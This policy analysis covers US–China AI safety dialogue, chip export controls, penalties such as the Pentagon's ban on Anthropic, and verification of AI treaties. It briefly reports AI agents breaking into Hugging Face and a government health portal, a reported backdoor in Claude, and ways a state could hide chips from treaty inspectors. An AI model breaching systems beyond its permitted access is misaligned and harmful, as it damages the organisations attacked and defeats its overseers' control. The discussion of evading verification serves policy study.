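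Sullivan also said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Chip controls probably add to that suspicion but may not have created it. The Soviet Union reacted similarly to the Baruch Plan in 1946, three years before the Western technology embargo began.

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called the affirmation "a breaking of the seal". It left both countries free to use AI in, for instance, early-warning systems, so it was narrower than the agreement the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

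About two weeks later the Biden administration widened the chip controls again, and China stopped selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Neither government withdrew the nuclear affirmation.

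China has not always kept safety talks separate from its disputes with the United States. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military channels, including talks on avoiding accidents at sea, and suspended climate talks. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. So Beijing is willing to punish Washington by withdrawing safety cooperation, though it did so over Taiwan, which it regards as part of China, and hasn't done so over US chip restrictions.

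The trade war may not be the only reason for the lack of official AI talks in 2025. Trump announced sweeping tariffs that April, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. It extended those restrictions in October, shortly before the two leaders agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. But Sullivan said that before the tariffs, he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue and found it not particularly interested. The United States also refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China spoke in favor of multilateral oversight.

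The gap in talks in 2025 is poor evidence of Chinese resentment, because the United States, which applied most of the pressure, was the side that didn't want to talk.

### Why the talks resumed

Officials told the Los Angeles Times before the May 2026 summit in Beijing that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the US government's position. They said alarm in Washington and Beijing over the model's hacking abilities had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. As late as that month, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

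Mythos also showed how far ahead American developers were. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said it had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". He added that some heads of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up because they lacked computing power. McGuire thinks China will accept limits only once it concludes that it might never catch up. But Remler was describing technologists, who don't decide Chinese policy. The Los Angeles Times adds that being behind can help Beijing in negotiations, because it has a history of claiming to be behind to win concessions.

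American accusations came both before and after the May summit. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, though it didn't claim that Beijing approved. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 that summer, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The first session of the dialogue still went ahead in September.

The two governments held the AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the AI session. This arrangement gave AI safety the attention of two powerful officials who already knew each other. But it also makes it harder to follow the recommendation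 of Sheehan, McGuire and others to keep chip controls out of the safety talks. If the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could lose its scheduled meetings even if both governments still want it.

Later that month Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel. The White House gave no starting date and didn't say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they warn each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) breaking into computers in the other country.

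During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. American systems caused both incidents, so Beijing had a reason to want warnings from Washington, whatever it thought of the chip controls.

The more detailed work was meant to follow in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, set out a possible agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would define a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. That last item is the nearest thing in these talks to a conditional penalty, and it came from a Chinese state outlet rather than from the United States, which relies on export controls.

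### The November chip rule

Bessent described the November plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule's licensing threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work among several buildings. Most exports of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too. Countries that tolerate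 evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

The rule could badly hurt Chinese AI companies. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated in October that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models. Alibaba warned that it might have to change some of its overseas data centre plans.

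A company falls under the rule because it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another restricted country. The company can't escape the rule by testing its models more carefully, and the Chinese government can't get it lifted by reporting accidents. In that sense the rule is a standing burden, whatever the US government's reasons for imposing it. The department is accepting comments until 18 January 2027 and could still change the details.

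China's Commerce Ministry protested the next day that Washington had stretched the idea of national security and departed from what the two leaders had agreed. It promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety.

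After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement is broader than the 2024 nuclear affirmation, but vaguer. It was not in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

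It is unclear whether the dialogue's planned November session took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described it as due that month. Alongside that description, Caixin ran an essay in which Gilad Abiri argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Associated Press and Bloomberg reports on the following week's quarrels mention neither a session nor a cancellation.

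### Beijing's response

A week after threatening countermeasures, China extended the suspension of its ban on mineral sales to the United States. The suspension was part of the Busan truce and was due to end in late November, but on the 24th the Commerce Ministry moved the end date to 27 January 2027. China had imposed the ban in response to American chip controls, so restoring it would have been an easy way to retaliate against the new controls.

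Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that Beijing had given up very little. The extension lasts only two months, about as long as the rest of the truce. Exporters still need licences, and a separate ban on sales to American military users remains.

On 30 November, China imposed worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts. It cited national security and didn't present the controls as a reply to the chip rule. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* places them in a wider series of measures. Five days earlier, the Trump administration had announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and it issued a warning about doing business in China within hours of the robot controls. The controls could be a response to the chip rule, the tariff plan or the American restrictions on Chinese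 robots, or to none of them. On 1 December, the Commerce Ministry repeated its claim that the remote-access rule was meant to suppress China's AI development.

Nothing in these exchanges suggested that Beijing had turned against the safety talks. Officers from the two armed forces met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They also agreed on an agenda for 2027. China had cancelled the same military talks in 2022 over Taiwan.

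Self-interest explains this restraint fairly well. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, officials in Beijing blamed divisions within the administration for the latest curbs, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected the new Congress in January to press for stricter chip controls. If Chinese officials expected worse to come and thought Trump might soften it, they had good reason to be friendly even if they were furious. Trump also gave them some grounds for hope on 23 November, when he helped to get Jensen Huang, a prominent critic of strict controls, reinstated as head of Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

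### Researchers kept meeting

American and Chinese researchers kept talking in 2025 while their governments did not. Yaqi Li argues in the China Focus essay that joint research on governing AI grew even as official cooperation collapsed. The longest-running example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019 and has had twelve rounds. Its members wrote a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and updated it in January 2026. The glossary matters because officials can't agree on which incidents to report if they mean different things by "loss of control".

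The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, have met five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants named five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed AI systems that deceive people. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities published that year, had 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China and the United States.

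Li gives three reasons why this work survived. Both countries face the same technical risks, so each can use the results at home. No official body assesses AI risks as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the climate, so the researchers fill a gap. Many of the researchers also know one another from earlier jobs. Funding from private foundations also protected the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, because neither government could end it by cutting a budget. Climate cooperation depended much more on the support of presidents and their envoys, and it shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

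This prize essay by Li, a recent graduate, lists meetings and publications but does not measure whether they grew overall. Li wrote it before the September dialogue and thought that no official framework might follow under Trump. When the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they narrowed it to basic research.

Even so, these contacts suggest that Washington's lack of interest explains the official silence of 2025 better than Chinese anger over chip controls does. The controls applied throughout that period, yet Chinese scientists with close ties to their government kept meeting Americans. Beijing could have stopped them if anger over chips had made contact on AI safety politically impossible in China.

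The research provides much less evidence on whether China would accept limits. Signing a list of red lines doesn't require a scientist to give up computing power or let inspectors into a data centre. Li also finds that the results of these dialogues rarely reach American policymakers, because the researchers who attend them and the analysts who brief Congress work in largely separate circles. Chinese institutions are closer to the state, which gives them more influence but leaves foreign partners unsure whether their Chinese colleagues are speaking freely.

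### How well each view fits

Punitive terms did not quickly end cooperation between the two governments. After four years of chip controls, they had agreed to more on AI safety than they had in Geneva. But they had not accepted any limits that would take much sacrifice to keep, so the view that punishment leads to later defection has hardly been tested. The first real test may be a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory, when Beijing would have to decide whether to use the channel.

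The Chinese complaints fit one version of that view quite well. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of going back on what the leaders had agreed, and an official who believes this has a reason to doubt the next American promise, whether or not the official is angry. But ministries choose their public words for effect, and accusing the other side of bad faith is a normal bargaining tactic.

Bessent credits the American lead for the talks, and Mythos is some evidence for his view. The timing gives less support to the case for tighter controls, because Washington was easing its chip licensing in early 2026, when the discussions began. Alarm over Mythos also doesn't show that pressure changed Chinese minds. The Trump administration had been the more reluctant side, so the model's main effect may have been to make the Americans willing to talk.

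No verified limit has followed. McGuire would expect this as long as China is close enough to hope to catch up. After the September summit, he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support. But someone who blames the controls for Chinese distrust would have predicted the same outcome.

The best evidence for conditional penalties comes from the trade truce. China suspended its mineral ban for a year, then for two more months, and can bring it back if the truce fails. Washington says its planned 20 percent tariff matches what China had already accepted, but has warned that it could double the rate if the trade talks collapse. Each side can see how to avoid the other's penalty, and the truce has survived a new chip rule. However, this approach has worked for goods, which customs officers can count. Neither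 government has offered to lift a penalty in return for safer AI, so conditional penalties remain untried in the AI dialogue.

### Why the order of events can't settle the cause

US chip controls have been in force since October 2022, before the first official AI talks with China, so there is no period of talks without them to use as a comparison. The evidence also comes from only one pair of countries, and the change of US administration partway through the talks altered both the pressure on China and Washington's interest in talking.

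The arrival of Mythos and then the summer's accidents make the effect of chip controls even harder to measure. Suppose the controls cut the chance of a new agreement in a given year from 60 percent to 30, and a frightening new model raises it back to 60. Someone who looked only at the agreements would conclude that the controls did no harm, when in fact they had cancelled the increase that the new model would otherwise have caused.

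Governments also choose when to apply pressure. American officials may go ahead with a chip rule when they expect the talks to continue, and hold back a harsher measure that they expect would end them. The record would then consist mostly of pressure that both sides could tolerate, so it would be a poor guide to the effects of a complete embargo or a one-sided compute cap.

The talks have required very little of either government. A warning about an escaped AI agent helps the country that receives it and somewhat embarrasses the sender, so both governments have a reason to exchange such warnings even if they dislike each other intensely. Resentment would be easier to detect if the two countries had made a commitment on AI that required sacrifices, but they haven't.

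The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses and the AI talks stop too, that could mean China is retaliating, or that the officials who ran both the trade and AI talks are no longer meeting. If the trade war resumes and Beijing still reports accidents through the incident channel, that would be good evidence that warnings can continue even under severe economic pressure.

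## Penalties between AI companies, and by governments on AI companies

Besides the cases between the US and Chinese governments, there have been at least six disputes involving companies, all since the start of 2025, though in several of them the two sides had little shared safety work to lose.

| Penalty | Stated reason | Could the target end it by complying? | Safety work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
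| US blacklists the Chinese developer Zhipu, January 2025 | Helping to modernise China's military | Only by petition | Zhipu missed a deadline for a safety framework |
| Anthropic ends OpenAI's general access to Claude, August 2025 | Breach of its terms of service | Unclear | The two published joint tests they had already run |
| US government bars Anthropic, February–March 2026 | Risk to military systems | Disputed | A testing agreement seems to have survived |
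| US floats sanctions over distillation, summer 2026 | Copying American models | In principle | The official AI dialogue went ahead |
| Alibaba bars its staff from Claude, summer 2026 | A reported backdoor | Perhaps, by fixing the flaw | No joint work known |
| OpenAI plans to end access for Cursor, which makes coding tools, August 2026 | SpaceX bought Cursor | Apparently only by changing owner | No joint work known |

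### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objecting that Claude could hardly be both a security risk and essential to security.

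The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls such a ban "a death sentence" for any company that relies on Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips. The formal designation in early March covered only Pentagon contracts.

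The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Her final ruling in August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought a refused contract term had prompted the exclusion, and saw no connection with the company's advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious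 intent. The government opposes Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant it.

Lin saw the penalty as punitive, while the majority and the Pentagon's supporters saw it as closer to denial. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

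It isn't clear that signing would have spared Anthropic the penalty. Government lawyers later told Lin that the company might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract allowed, which she took as an admission that accepting the terms would not have helped. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Both would still have been true if Anthropic had signed. A company that read these arguments before the next ultimatum would have less reason to give in, because it would doubt that doing so would prevent the penalty.

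But the lawyers wrote their filing months later to defend a penalty already in place, so it is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. On 4 March a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about new contract language and told him "we are very close here". Lin herself thought the government might well have made a quiet deal once it had punished Anthropic in public.

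### Whether Anthropic's safety work with the government continued

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that no punishment would change its position on the two uses, but it kept helping the same government in other ways. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost until it could switch to another provider. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing its Mythos model to outsiders in April, and it later gave government partners access and free help securing critical software.

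An official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) saw progress with the White House that month but none with the Pentagon. The National Security Agency, though part of the Pentagon, was still likely to keep getting Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the White House chief of staff approved this because intelligence agencies were short of the newest Nvidia chips and Mythos could run on older ones.

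Formal safety testing seems to have continued too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models for national security risks, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, says that three new agreements build on the earlier ones and that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which takes some trust.

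The Commerce Department apparently kept its agreement to test Claude even though several of its offices had removed Claude from their own systems in March. However, the announcement doesn't give the date of the renegotiation or the number of Anthropic models CAISI tested after the dispute began.

The clearest interruption came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear warheads. It told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. The agency had helped Anthropic build a filter to detect dangerous nuclear questions put to Claude, but it is unclear whether the orders affected that project.

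Lin's order of 26 March makes the later cooperation harder to interpret. Most of the penalty was already on hold when Anthropic released Mythos and when CAISI announced its new agreements, so we can't tell how Anthropic would have behaved after several years under the full ban. Anthropic also had many reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, and it had the money to wait for the courts. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, with the designation still in force.

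Anthropic weakened one safety commitment in a policy that took effect on 24 February, three days before the penalties. The policy narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic would delay a dangerous model, and allows it to proceed if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* attributes the change to competition between developers, which fits the timing better than resentment over the penalties does.

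The penalty may have had more effect on other companies. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Employees of several AI companies told Lin's court that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. If they are right, some developers will not propose limits on how governments use their models.

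### Measures that named Chinese and American developers

US measures against individual Chinese developers have lasted longer. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, on its Entity List of restricted companies, saying its research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed this. It can ask to be removed, but the reason it was listed has little to do with how safely it builds its models.

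At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It missed that deadline, which fell a month after the blacklisting. Mistral, a French developer that had made the same promise and faced no such penalty, also missed it, so Zhipu's failure to publish may not have been retaliation.

Xiao recounts that in July 2026 an open model from Z.ai, a blacklisted company, helped to contain the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The help was valuable, but it gives little evidence of whether Z.ai is willing to cooperate, because anyone can run an open model without asking its developer.

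The sanctions Bessent floated that summer could in principle be lifted once a company stopped distilling its rivals' models. But American officials would find it hard to tell when it had stopped, because a developer can collect a rival's outputs through intermediaries.

Alibaba's ban on Claude over the reported backdoor probably cost Anthropic little. Anthropic had already cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up revenue that Amodei puts at several hundred million dollars. If there was a backdoor, Alibaba was right to stop using the product. But the ban may still discourage incident warnings, because a developer that expects to lose customers whenever someone reports a flaw has a reason not to disclose its flaws.

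### When companies cut each other off

WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic told the magazine that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. It also promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

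On 27 August, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found two OpenAI models too willing to help with harmful requests, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

Anthropic's own report dates the tests to June and early July, before the cut-off, so they don't show that cooperation survived a penalty. Only the publication came afterwards. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) mentions no second round.

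OpenAI made a similar move a year later. On 28 August 2026, it announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed doing so on 12 November. Cursor's new owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. Like the remote-access chip rule, the measure depends on who owns the customer, so Cursor probably could not reverse it by behaving better.

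The same rivals were agreeing about safety two weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. OpenAI had lost its general access to Claude thirteen months earlier, but this evidently didn't stop Altman from following Anthropic's lead. However, both companies' models had broken into other organisations' computers that year, so each had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny. Musk's post didn't commit him to anything, and Altman's pledge will mean more once the evaluators have started work.

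### How companies differ from states

Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic less than three weeks after the company sued. Chinese companies also sometimes win in American courts. In 2021 a judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of the phone maker Xiaomi, and the Pentagon dropped it two months later. But the Chinese government has no court whose orders Washington would obey. A company that complies and is still punished can sue, so courts can give it some of the assurance that states have to provide for themselves. The appeals ruling shows that this protection can be limited when judges defer to the government on national security.

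Staff also move between rival companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. People who move take methods and friendships with them, and perhaps resentments. Two weeks after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, some of its employees joined Google employees in filing a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Chinese officials seem very unlikely to support Washington in a similar way.

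Competition law restricts what companies may do together. Felstead explains that if developers agreed to pause work on a dangerous type of model, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output. He suggests that fear of regulators may be why the 2025 exercise covered only public models. Amodei's and Altman's pledges carry less legal risk if each company acts on its own.

The same law makes joint penalties difficult. A single developer can usually refuse to supply a rival. If several developers agreed to cut off a company that had broken a safety agreement, that company could sue them for an illegal boycott. A treaty between states could include such a penalty much more easily.

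A penalty or a takeover can end a company. Full enforcement of Hegseth's ban might have closed Anthropic, and a company that expects to close has little to gain from keeping its promises. A takeover can also make a customer part of a rival, as happened with Cursor, even if the customer behaves as it did before.

### Whether an exception protects safety work

These cases show that penalties do not always end safety cooperation, but they are not enough to estimate how often penalties do end it. Companies publicise joint tests and seldom announce the ones they decided against, so the public record probably makes cooperation look more durable than it is.

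Only one of the six penalties explicitly exempted safety work, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever used that exemption for new tests. Such an exemption is also hard to apply because the same access can be useful for both competition and safety. WIRED reported that OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, as well as on prompts about self-harm and child abuse. Anthropic would have to decide which tests counted as safety work, and it might count fewer of them during a dispute.

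Trump's order to federal agencies made no exception for safety work. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic seems to have remained in place, while the nuclear agency stopped working with the company. The order applied to every agency, so its wording can't explain the difference.

Outside testers may offer better protection than an exception. When rivals test each other's models, either can end the arrangement by withdrawing access. If CAISI or an embedded evaluator does the testing, a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic need not interrupt the testing. But CAISI answers to the government, and a company could dismiss its embedded evaluators unless a contract or law prevented it.

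## Where the historical comparisons fail for AI

Outside evaluators can test only the models and data centres they know about. Inspectors under past arms treaties had the same problem, but a battleship is hard to hide, while anyone with access to an AI model can copy it in minutes. How much this matters depends on whether a rival can also hide its chips.

### What inspectors could find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide checking an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, steering new chips to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. They think inspectors could manage the monitored chips with today's technology, if only by having them switched off. Steering new chips also looks feasible, because one company makes the extreme ultraviolet machines, another makes almost all advanced logic chips, and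 three make high-bandwidth memory.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Satellites reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but smaller sites can look like ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. It has located the buildings for only 15 percent of them, although it looked only for large sites.

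The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster above 16 H100s, but satellites reliably find only clusters roughly 600 times that size or larger. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ calculations, the treaty's limit, in about a month. Enforcing limits that strict would depend on chip records, informants and spies.

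A rival might also try to hide something much larger. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle put 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Mines and excavated caverns would be easier to maintain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests copying the IAEA's practice of checking building designs, to confirm that a declared data centre has no secret rooms. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters.

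Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but think physical inspections can often replace them. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, doubt that rivals would allow the access required. They argue that nuclear weapons need scarce components that inspectors can monitor, whereas checking an AI system means seeing its code and data. This objection is strong against rules about what a model may do, but weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can count without reading any code.

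Punitive terms could make hidden chips harder to find. A Chinese company that smuggled its chips has a reason to hide them, because declaring them at the start of an agreement would mean confessing to the smuggling. Iraq faced a similar dilemma. An amnesty for smuggling could help. If an embargo also speeds up China's own chip industry, as its critics argue, it would add factories outside the small group that Koopmanschap and Barten want to watch. But a well-enforced embargo would leave fewer chips to find, so the greatest danger comes from an embargo that is harsh but poorly enforced.

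### When one violation could be decisive

If Russia had hidden a few warships in the Black Sea in the 1860s, Britain would still have had time to respond. A secret AI project might produce a lead that nobody could reverse, and the threat of later punishment would then do little to deter it.

The invented yearly game shows what this does to penalties. Suppose each undetected year of cheating now brings a 10 percent chance of a decisive lead, worth 100 to the rival. If the stronger side has a 0.2 chance of catching the rival each year, the value of cheating is:

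*V* = 5 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × *V*))

This gives about 39.8, compared with 30 for complying.

| Case | Complying | Cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No burden, chance of capture 0.2 | 30 | 39.8 | Cheat |
| Same, but capture leaves the rival with 0 | 30 | 34.7 | Cheat |
| No burden, chance of capture 0.5 | 30 | 23.5 | Comply |
| Burden of 1, chance of capture 0.5 | 20 | 23.5 | Cheat |

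The rival would comply in all four cases if it had no chance of a decisive lead. Given that chance, better detection deters cheating, but even the harshest penalty does not. Adding a standing burden cancels the benefit of better detection, so the burden is more dangerous when the stakes are this high. An embargo could offset this by making a decisive lead less likely, but in the last case it would have to cut the yearly chance from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

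Decisive leads may be rare, however. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, because they could catch up by stealing or distilling its models, or sabotage its data centres. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task.) If this is right, later punishment remains more effective than it would be if decisive leads were common.

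*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country would have to respond to a secret advance. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused. It takes that long because about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's work, which helps it less as the gap closes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years a secret project could catch up in 5.74 months, so deterring one takes more monitoring. Eventually the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement.

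In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain a voluntary pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Even the longer pause is far short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test.

The model supports McGuire's case in one respect. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Keeping China short of chips would therefore leave more time to respond. But the model's inputs come from a scenario, and Gan takes each country's payoffs as given, so the model can't show whether an embargo would make China less willing to sign. In the same model, verified safety research by both countries extends the pause to 25.5 months, and a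 rival that resents its treatment might be slow to join such research.

### How quickly a punished rival recovers

Germany announced its rearmament sixteen years after the Treaty of Versailles. Chinese AI models, by contrast, are only months behind American ones, so a punished developer could regain its position while the officials who suffered the punishment were still in office. The stronger side would benefit from its terms for less time, and the rival would be more likely to remember them when it recovered.

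Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, and Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that AI developers would leak their key ideas even with security that tight. Rivals would stay close behind. A country that punitive terms set back by only a few months might also resent them less. But recovering quickly would not reassure a government that expects new controls each time it catches up.

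### Defeat without occupation

China could answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, so nobody can occupy it and replace its government as the Allies did in Germany and Japan after World War II. Its leaders would remain in power under punitive terms and decide what their citizens heard about those terms, which makes imposing them riskier than the German and Japanese cases suggest.

Some people hope that an overwhelming AI lead would remove this obstacle, but trying to gain that kind of advantage could cause a war well before the attempt succeeded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that AI might help a country find an enemy's missiles and submarines and destroy them before they could be used. Even the suspicion that a rival could do so might lead nuclear powers to put their weapons on hair-trigger alert.

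The comparison with 1945 fits companies better. A new owner can replace a company's managers, and a government can sometimes break the company up, so the people who resented the punishment might no longer be making the decisions.

### Dangers the punisher shares

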